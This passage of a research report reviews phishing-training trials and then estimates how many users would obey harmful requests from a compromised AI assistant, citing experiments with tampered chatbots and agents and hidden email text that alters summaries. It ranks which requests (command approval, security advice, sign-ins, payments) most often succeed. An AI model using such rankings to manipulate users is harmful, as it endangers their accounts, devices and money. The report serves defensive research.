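The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed simulated phishing emails that the provider sent to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. The provider had randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had clicked on. In the fifth, the control group, they saw only an error page.

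The average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The choice of email made a much larger difference. A message about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for one about the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The 1.7 points probably understate how much a lesson helped the people who saw it. Employees saw a lesson only after clicking, but everyone in a trained group counted as trained. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and the share who had ever clicked then rose steadily. If 30% of a trained group had seen a lesson by the time of a typical email, and the lessons affected nobody else, they lowered the click rate among those people by nearly six points. That would be a useful reduction, but still small compared with the difference in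 click rates between a weak email and a strong one.

People closed between 37% and 51% of the lessons immediately, depending on the type of lesson. More than half of all lessons ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24%.

People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who opened one but never finished it. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a static lesson did no better than those who didn't. But finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, while finishing a static one took only a click at the bottom of the page, so different kinds of people may have finished each.

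The compulsory yearly course made no visible difference. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue for it.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) also found no benefit from compulsory courses. Rozema and Davis randomly assigned employees of an American financial technology company to a video course with a quiz, the same course with interactive exercises, or no training until the experiment was over. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the experiment then received one simulated phishing email. Neither course had a detectable effect on how many people clicked the link or reported the email. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, too few to detect a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

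### When a lesson made things worse

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that embedded training backfired. The study was run with a large company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Only half of the employees saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering their password or enabling a harmful attachment.

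Each half received about 59,000 emails. Employees in the training half did something dangerous 2,730 times (about 4.6%), compared with 2,155 times (about 3.7%) in the other half.

The training page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is only a possible explanation. It fits later interviews at a Swiss company, where some employees mistook the test for a real attack and thought the training page meant that the IT department had stopped it.

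Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better. The company randomly assigned a third of the employees to see no warnings, a third to see a short warning that the email looked suspicious, and a third to see one that also gave reasons. Employees did something dangerous 2,994 times without a warning, 998 times with the short one and 893 times with the detailed one. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance. These results probably overstate how well the warnings work, because the company added them only to simulated phishing emails. Employees therefore never saw a false alarm from them and had little chance to get used to them.

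The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimate that if an attacker wrote to 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and one of them would probably do so within five minutes. One employee's report can therefore protect many colleagues who would have clicked. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months, and in the last five months their reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns.

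### A reminder may work as well as a lesson

The best evidence that embedded training can help comes from a later experiment by the Zurich group. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. In the control group, 127 people entered their credentials at least once, and ten did so all three times. In a group that saw a lesson after each mistake, 151 entered their credentials at least once, but only one did so all three times.

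However, a simple reminder worked about as well. The morning after their first mistake, people in another group received an email instead of a lesson. It was copied to their manager and warned that another mistake would mean compulsory training. Of the 136 people in this group who made a mistake, two fell for all three phishing emails. This group also clicked on fewer phishing links than the group with lessons.

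The researchers conclude that embedded training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, because few employees read the lessons and even those who made the most mistakes learned little from them. The control group got no reminder because nobody told them they had failed a test. Promising a box of chocolates for correct reports made no difference.

If the benefit comes from a reminder, it should wear off, which could explain why the two Zurich experiments disagree. The researchers timed the shorter one to catch any such effect, citing earlier work in which the benefit of an exercise lasted about 10 to 30 days. In the longer experiment, the emails arrived almost two months apart on average, so many employees may have forgotten the previous one.

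Compulsory lessons might do more than optional ones, but the evidence is weak. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year. Employees who fell for a simulated attack had to complete a short lesson before resuming work. The attacks' success rate halved within six months.

Every employee was subject to this rule, so there was no untrained group to show whether something else had caused the drop. Some emails were also far more convincing than others. One that imitated a notice from a project-management program fooled 36% of recipients, while several fooled fewer than 1%. The tests began in January, and in July and August most employees were on a compulsory holiday and received less email. The variation in emails or the holiday could have produced part of the improvement.

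### Why the people who click distort the results

Most employers have no control group and judge their training by who clicks in successive tests. Hydari and colleagues show how badly this can mislead, using the 17 campaigns at an American university described earlier. Employees who had clicked on one email, and so had seen a lesson, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. The lesson went only to people who had just shown that they were likely to click, so the difference doesn't show that the lesson doubled the risk.

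A common remedy is to compare each employee's behaviour with that person's own average. In these data, this method reverses the result, so that a click followed by a lesson appears to make the next click 8.8 points less likely. This result is also false. Each employee received only about ten emails, so every click noticeably raises their average and makes whatever they do next look good by comparison.

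Hydari and colleagues therefore made two other corrections. One accounts for lasting differences between employees, using information such as their job, department and whether they clicked on the first email they received. The other weights the records to account for how earlier clicks and reports affect who clicks, and therefore who sees a lesson. A click followed by a lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 percentage points with only the first correction, and by 7.1 with both. The researchers treat these figures as the likely lower and upper limits.

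This doesn't show that the lessons did harm, because everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, and the data cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. Because clicking did them no harm, people may have learned that it is safe, and the lesson may have been too weak to change their minds. Those who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson page did slightly worse afterwards than those who left within 10 seconds. But a click followed by a lesson also made people 0.8 points more likely to report the next email.

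The researchers then examined whether it mattered how similar the next email was. They recorded which of five cues each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity, and references to the university's internal affairs. They measured similarity as

similarity = number of cues in both emails / number of cues in either email.

If one email uses authority and urgency, and the next uses urgency and curiosity, they share one of three cues, so their similarity is about 0.33. Using both corrections, the researchers found that a click raised the chance of another by 4.1 percentage points when the emails had no cues in common, and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical.

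People did not find it easier to resist an email similar to the one that had just fooled them, which suggests that the lessons had not taught them to recognise the trick. The researchers think people sort their email by habit, and that the same cues trigger the same response. It is also possible that some people are always vulnerable to a particular cue, such as urgency, and that correcting for general differences between employees did not fully remove this effect.

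The lesson's design also seemed to matter. The chance of another click increased by 6.2 points after a page with none of the features the researchers recorded, but by only 1.3 points after pages that explained the emotions or mental shortcuts the attacker had exploited. When the page also urged people to report suspicious emails, the increase was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. Pointing out the suspicious parts of the email made the result slightly worse.

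However, the university did not assign these designs at random. Pages about emotions and shortcuts followed only emails that appealed to curiosity, and people who clicked on such emails were less likely to click again in any case. This kind of lesson looks promising, but a randomised trial would have to confirm that it works.

### How quickly the benefit fades

Longer training can improve people's ability to recognise phishing for several months. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied a German state surveying office where all employees attended a three- to four-hour tutorial that partly covered phishing. Before the tutorial and at intervals afterwards, the researchers tested volunteers by having each sort 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing and half genuine.

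Someone who called every email phishing would catch every attack without having any skill. The researchers therefore used a measure called sensitivity, or *d′*, which also takes false alarms into account. If *H* is the share of phishing emails that a person correctly identifies, and *F* is the share of genuine emails that the person wrongly calls phishing, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Guessing gives a score of zero. Average sensitivity was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 immediately afterwards and 1.60 after four months. After six months, it was no longer significantly better than before the tutorial.

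Different people took the test at each stage, and the six-month group had only 37 people, so a small benefit may have remained. Reminders at six months restored part of the skill, with average scores of 1.80 after a video and 1.73 after a set of interactive examples. People who had seen these reminders still scored better than the untrained group half a year later, although the researchers could retest only 17 people from the video group and 12 from the interactive group.

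These results show how well people can spot phishing when they are looking for it. The volunteers knew they were taking a test, and the screenshots displayed the address behind each link. Even right after the tutorial, they missed about a fifth of the phishing emails. At work, people also have to become suspicious without being prompted, and the Zurich group's experiments suggest that inattention is a bigger problem there than ignorance.

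Simply knowing about phishing may not help much either. For *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), Diaz, Sherman and Joshi sent simulated phishing emails to 1,350 American students and later surveyed those who had opened one. Among respondents, 80% of those who said they understood phishing had clicked, compared with 28% of those who had not known about it. But the researchers ran the survey after revealing the test, so some students may have learned about phishing from falling for it. Students with security training had clicked less often, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

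### What carries over to an assistant

Phishing lessons mostly teach people to look for the kind of evidence that an assistant's summary removes. A short lesson in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) covered nine common signs of phishing. The table groups these signs and shows what would be left of each after an assistant summarized the message.

| Sign taught in the lesson | What a user would see in an assistant's summary |
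|---|---|
| Generic greeting, lack of personal details | No greeting, and perhaps correct details from the assistant's memory |
| Grammatical errors | Usually none, because the assistant rewrites the text |
| Mismatch between the sender and the rest of the email | Nothing, unless the user opens the original |
| Suspicious attachment | Perhaps a mention of the attachment, without its full name |
| Strange web address, or one without a secure connection | The address, if the user checks the link; a QR code would hide it |
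| Urgent or threatening language | The deadline or threat, perhaps in calmer words |
| Request for personal information | The request, but from an assistant that sometimes has good reason to ask |

Without these signs, a harmful request should be harder to resist. Rozema and Davis rated their simulated emails on a scale developed by NIST, on which an email is hard to detect if it has few visible faults and fits the recipient's work well. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones. A false notice in the summary of a real project would probably rate as hard. Training might even make the notice more convincing, since someone who has learned to look for spelling mistakes and odd senders could take a tidy summary as evidence that the notice is genuine.

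Lessons about how to respond to a request should carry over to assistants better than lessons about what phishing looks like. Users can open their bank's website from a bookmark, or call a supplier on a number they already have, whether the request came from an email or an assistant. Learning to notice pressure, which the more promising lessons at the university taught, should carry over too. Hydari and colleagues summarise a 2017 field experiment with 355 people, in which Jensen and colleagues found that mindfulness training protected people better than training in rules. Mindfulness here means pausing to consider what a message asks for and why, which people can do without seeing a sender or link.

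None of these field studies trained people to question an AI's output, or tested whether they would refuse a harmful request from an assistant. HAT-Lab let people practise with compromised agents, but measured only what they said afterwards about being more careful. It is therefore unknown whether even the more promising kinds of lesson would help people who use AI assistants.

An employer could test whether a lesson about assistants works by giving it to a random half of its staff, then placing a harmless imitation of an attack in everyone's summaries a month later and again after six months. It would need to count how many people in each half followed the false request and how many refused genuine ones, since a lesson that made people distrust everything would make the assistant much less useful. It would also have to explain the exercise clearly, because employees who thought the company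 had caught a real attack might trust the assistant more afterwards, as some people seem to have done with email in the first Zurich experiment.

Reporting could also work with assistants, as long as someone notices the problem. If text hidden in an email caused a strange summary, the security team can search other people's inboxes for the same email and remove it before their assistants read it.

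## An estimate of how many users would comply

No study has measured how many people would carry out a harmful request from an assistant they had used for months. The estimates below are this report's own calculations, which combine figures from experiments that each resemble that situation in some way. They estimate the share of people who would comply after seeing the request.

### The nearest cases

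*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines scams in which criminals befriend people online and then persuade them to invest in something fraudulent. In an experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human persuaded 18%.

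Those percentages represent ten people for the AI and four for the human, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI's success rate runs from about 24% to 68%. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so the choice of app may explain part of the difference. The volunteers also thought they were doing a favour for a new friend, and most people don't see a request from an assistant that way.

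In a telephone experiment reported in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) contacted 644 people with an average age of 86. A stranger claiming to be from an invented government agency told them about suspicious activity on a file linked to their retirement benefits. Of the 644, about 12% gave the caller personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. But only 203 people answered the phone or called the agency themselves, and among them the rates were about 38% and 15%.

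The table compares these two experiments with the most relevant cases from earlier sections.

| Study | Source of the request | Length of acquaintance | Act measured | Result | Closeness to a long-used assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydari and colleagues | Simulated phishing emails at work | None | Entering credentials | 2.99% of recipients | Low |
| Yu and colleagues | Invented government agency | None | Giving personal information | 12% of those contacted, about 38% of those reached | Low |
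| *Social Phishing* | Apparent friend, or a stranger | An existing friendship, or none | Entering a working password | 72% for a friend, 16% for a stranger | Medium: a long history, but with a person |
| Ho and colleagues | Colleague's hijacked account | Often slight | Losing an account that the attacker then used for phishing | About 1 in 1,800 colleagues contacted | Medium: a trusted channel, but careless messages |
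| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | AI posing as a person | Seven days | Installing a harmless app | 46% | Medium: repeated contact, but no known AI |
| Jones and colleagues | Chatbot with a good record | A few minutes | Adopting the chatbot's answer | 67% when students had seen that its earlier advice was right | Low: a belief, with nothing at stake |
| Lit and colleagues | Company security chatbot | One session | Weakening a practice laptop's security | 53% or 67% of requests | Medium: realistic advice, but no long history |
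| Anthropic | Coding agent | One session | Approving a dangerous command | 86.4% | Medium: a realistic prompt in a test environment |
| *Beware EviLLM* | Tampered ChatGPT session | One session | Submitting two programs with planted flaws | 81% | Medium: a real product, but hidden harm |
| Li and colleagues | Tampered agents | About 40 minutes | Noticing an attack | 8.6% with a static notice | Medium: realistic agents, but no compliance rate |

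Compliance rates range from less than 0.1% to 86%. The lowest come from people using ordinary email, who had real accounts at risk and could easily overlook the message. The highest come from volunteers working with an AI on a task set by researchers. The people in long relationships were dealing with friends or colleagues, and those who knowingly dealt with an AI had used it for one session at most.

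### An estimate from phishing emails

One approach is to start with an ordinary phishing rate and adjust it for familiarity. This requires a measure called odds. If *p* is the chance that someone complies, then

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If 20% of people comply, for example, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. In the Indiana experiment, the odds of entering a password were 0.72 / 0.28, or 2.57, when the message seemed to come from a friend, and 0.16 / 0.84, or 0.19, when it came from a stranger. The odds ratio is about 13.5.

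In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analysed, 2.99% of recipients submitted their credentials, which gives odds of 0.031. Multiplying by 13.5 gives odds of 0.416. The formula for turning odds back into a rate is

*p* = odds / (1 + odds),

so the estimated compliance rate is 0.416 / 1.416, or about 29%.

The estimate depends on the choice to use odds. A friend's name made the Indiana students about 4.5 times as likely to comply, and multiplying 2.99% by 4.5 gives only 13%. It also raised their compliance by 56 percentage points, and adding those to 2.99% gives 59%. Multiplying the odds never produces a rate above 100%, whereas multiplying a starting rate of 30% by 4.5 would give 135%. But familiarity may not multiply the odds by the same amount for students in 2005 and for people who use an assistant today.

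The starting rate and the size of the familiarity effect are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana odds ratio is about 7.4 to 23.9. In the party-picture experiment that Schneier quotes, 42.5% of people clicked on a stranger's link on Facebook and 20% clicked on it in an email, which gives a smaller odds ratio of about 3. This ratio measures the effect of sending a message where it seems more natural, without any friendship between sender and recipient.

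*Real-World Phishing Experiments*, by Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, gives a higher starting rate. In its experiments, which were based on an online auction site, about 11% of users gave up their credentials. Another option is to count only people who opened the email. In the university campaigns that tracked opens, 35.15% of recipients opened the email, which implies that about 8.5% of those who opened it submitted their credentials. This figure is approximate because the university did not track both opens and submissions in every campaign.

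| Starting rate | Odds ratio | Estimated compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.99% (all recipients at the university) | 13.5 (friend compared with stranger) | 29% |
| 2.99% | 7.4 (low end of the interval) | 19% |
| 2.99% | 23.9 (high end of the interval) | 42% |
| 2.99% | 3 (Facebook compared with email) | 8% |
| 8.5% (those who opened the email) | 3 | 22% |
| 11% (auction site) | 3 | 27% |
| 11% | 13.5 | 63% |

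The 29% estimate uses a starting rate that is too low, because it includes people who never opened the email, and a multiplier that is probably too high, because a friend's name also gets people to open a message. Using the 8.5% starting rate and the odds ratio of 3 instead gives 22%. An estimate of 20% to 30% therefore seems reasonable for a false sign-in page, although the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

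### An estimate from experiments with AI

A second approach uses the earlier formula to build the rate from two steps, noticing and acting.

HAT-Lab provides the detection rate of 8.6% for people who saw only a static notice. Suppose that people who notice nothing have a 0.6 chance of acting, and people who notice have a 0.2 chance. Then

compliance rate = 0.086 × 0.2 + 0.914 × 0.6 ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

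With the interruptive alert, which raised detection to 25%, the result is 50%.

The value of 0.6 has some support. In the first conversation of the quiz experiment by Jones and colleagues, before the chatbot had any track record, it won 61% of the disagreements in which it defended a false answer. The participants who set up a laptop with a compromised chatbot also carried out between half and two-thirds of its harmful requests. The value of 0.2 is closer to a guess and may be too low, since four of the nine people who distrusted that chatbot's advice followed it anyway.

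The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Values tried | Estimated compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Share who notice | 2.7% to 50% | 59% down to 40% |
| Chance of acting after noticing | 0 to 0.8 | 55% up to 62% |
| Chance of acting without noticing | 0.1 to 0.9 | 11% up to 84% |

The estimate depends most on how likely people are to act when they don't notice the attack, because more than nine in ten don't notice it. Raising that chance by ten percentage points raises the estimate by about nine. The same increase in the chance of acting after noticing adds less than one point, so the guess of 0.2 for that chance has little effect on the estimate. Raising the detection rate by ten points lowers the estimate by four.

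The share of users who would comply is the most important number, but it is hard to infer from experiments on belief. The quiz measured which answer people chose, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no evidence that AI's effects on people's attitudes were correlated with its effects on their behaviour. A chatbot that wins 61% of arguments about physics may get far fewer than 61% of users to type in a password.

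The detection rate may not apply here either. HAT-Lab's agents mostly hid their faults inside finished work, whereas a user can see a request to sign in or send money. If half of users noticed something wrong with such a request, the estimate would fall to 40%. A warning might also make people hesitate even if they notice nothing specific, which the calculation leaves out.

### Why one estimate is twice the other

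The estimate from phishing emails starts with people who had real accounts to protect and no obligation to respond, while the volunteers in the AI experiments had agreed to complete tasks and had almost nothing to lose. The two estimates would match, at about 29%, if people who notice nothing had a 0.3 chance of acting instead of 0.6 (0.086 × 0.2 + 0.914 × 0.3 ≈ 0.29).

The telephone experiment suggests that both values could be right, for different requests. Of the 203 people who spoke to the false agency, 97 raised doubts and gave no information. Of the other 106, most of whom raised no doubts, nearly three-quarters gave some personal information, but only about 30% gave digits from their Social Security number. People who suspect nothing may usually go along with a request that seems to carry little risk, but hold back when asked for information they have learned to guard. However, the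 participants were much older than most users of AI assistants, and 13% of the full sample had dementia.

The email figure is therefore the better guide to how many users would give up a password, and the figure from AI experiments to how many would follow advice whose harm they cannot see. It would be a mistake to apply an average of 29% and 57% to every harmful request.

### Ranges for different requests

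The ranges below are for an ordinary user who has had no special warning and sees one well-made request from an assistant they have used for months. These ranges are judgements based on the evidence, not statistical confidence intervals. Two requests have separate rows for an easier and a harder version.

| Request | Plausible compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Follow harmful security advice | 35–65% |
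| Sign in at a link | 10–40% |
| Approve a command that a coding agent proposes | 60–90% |
| Copy a command and run it | 10–50% |
| Pay an expected bill using changed bank details | 5–30% |
| Send money to a stranger without an expected reason | 1–10% |

**Security advice.** The laptop experiment is the main evidence for this range. The range extends well below the rates observed there because participants were told to use the chatbot and had no real data to protect. It does not go lower because real users, like the participants, would see no immediate harm from turning off a safeguard, and doing so often makes the computer more convenient. Compliance should also vary with the advice. Four of the six people whom the compromised chatbot told to run several antivirus programs trusted it on that task, compared with one of the six it told to turn off the screen lock.

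**Signing in.** An estimated 10% to 40% of users would enter their credentials if an attacker could show them a false sign-in notice. This range covers most of the results from the phishing calculation. Its upper limit is below the 63% that came from combining the highest starting rate with the full effect of a friend's name, because that combination probably exaggerates the influence of an assistant. Browsers and password managers also stop some people who have already decided to sign in.

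**Running a command.** Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. Programmers with their own work at risk would probably be more careful, but they may also be more used to clicking "Allow". Clicking a button takes far less effort than opening a terminal, which many people have never used, and pasting in a command. The closest figure for a similar effort is the 46% who installed an app for the AI partner, and that app was harmless.

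**Sending money.** Surveys of fraud victims give some idea of how often people pay. *Exposed to Scams*, by the FINRA Foundation, which is linked to the body that oversees American brokers, surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money.

The 23% is almost certainly too high an estimate for everyone who encounters a scam, because people who lose money have more reason to report it and to answer a survey about it. The median loss in the survey was $600, compared with $152 in a 2018 report based on the complaints service the respondents came from. According to that passage, which the SCARS Institute reproduces, only 11% of people scammers contacted by telephone lost money, while FINRA gives a figure of 53% for social media.

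The type of scam probably explains much of that gap. Online purchase scams had the highest rates of loss, and a shopper has already decided to pay someone. A user with an expected bill also already plans to pay, so the range for a changed account number on that bill is higher than the range for an unexplained payment. The upper limit of 30% is little more than a guess, because none of these studies tested a false bill.

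The evidence that people give money after talking to an AI concerns very small sums. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else. About four and a half months later, it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Donating part of a bonus to a genuine charity is too different from paying a stranger out of savings to justify a higher range.

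### What would raise or lower the figures

Users are probably less likely to comply with an odd request. In the Indiana experiment, an ordinary message from a friend fooled 72% of students, while a message garbled by a programming error fooled 53%, so the odds of being fooled fell by more than half. The same reduction in odds would lower the 29% estimate to 16%, though oddness may not explain the whole difference.

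Compliance can also fall when a response is easy to check and something prompts the user to check it. In HAT-Lab, the interruptive alert raised detection from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with invented sources. Under the same assumptions as before about how likely users are to act, compliance would fall from 56% to 40%. For the comparison of ride prices, which was much harder to check, detection rose only from 7.9% to 15%, and compliance would fall from 57% to 54%.

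Users should comply less often when they can see that the stakes are high. In the telephone experiment, people were much less willing to give Social Security digits than other personal details, and a user who is about to send a month's salary has an obvious reason to pause. This protection disappears if the attacker can hide the stakes, because a command that steals every password on a computer looks as harmless as one that clears disk space.

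Users should be more likely to comply with a request that fits the task. If a natural setting tripled the odds of compliance, as Facebook seems to have done for the party pictures, a rate of 10% would become 25%. The increase would be larger for an agent's request for access to an account it needs to finish a booking than for a sign-in notice that interrupts an unrelated task.

Urgency probably also raises compliance, but there is no reliable multiplier for it. It most likely works by stopping people from using a check they know about, such as calling the supplier, so it should matter most for requests that are easy to verify.

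The effect of the assistant's memory of the user is harder to estimate. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examined how added workplace details affect the way people judge AI-written phishing messages, but its participants knew the messages were simulated and only chose what they would do, so their answers cannot be used as a compliance rate. In the five-day trial, a chatbot's memory had no detectable effect on whether people accepted absurd suggestions. The calculations therefore include no separate increase for memory. Memory may mainly help an attacker choose a request that suits the user's current work.

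Finally, an attacker who controls an assistant for weeks can make more than one request. If each request succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each request had a 10% chance of success, 41% of users would comply with at least one of five requests. The real figure would probably be lower, because people who refuse one request are more likely than others to refuse the next, as the university's phishing campaigns showed. Each extra request also gives the user another chance to notice the attack and report it.
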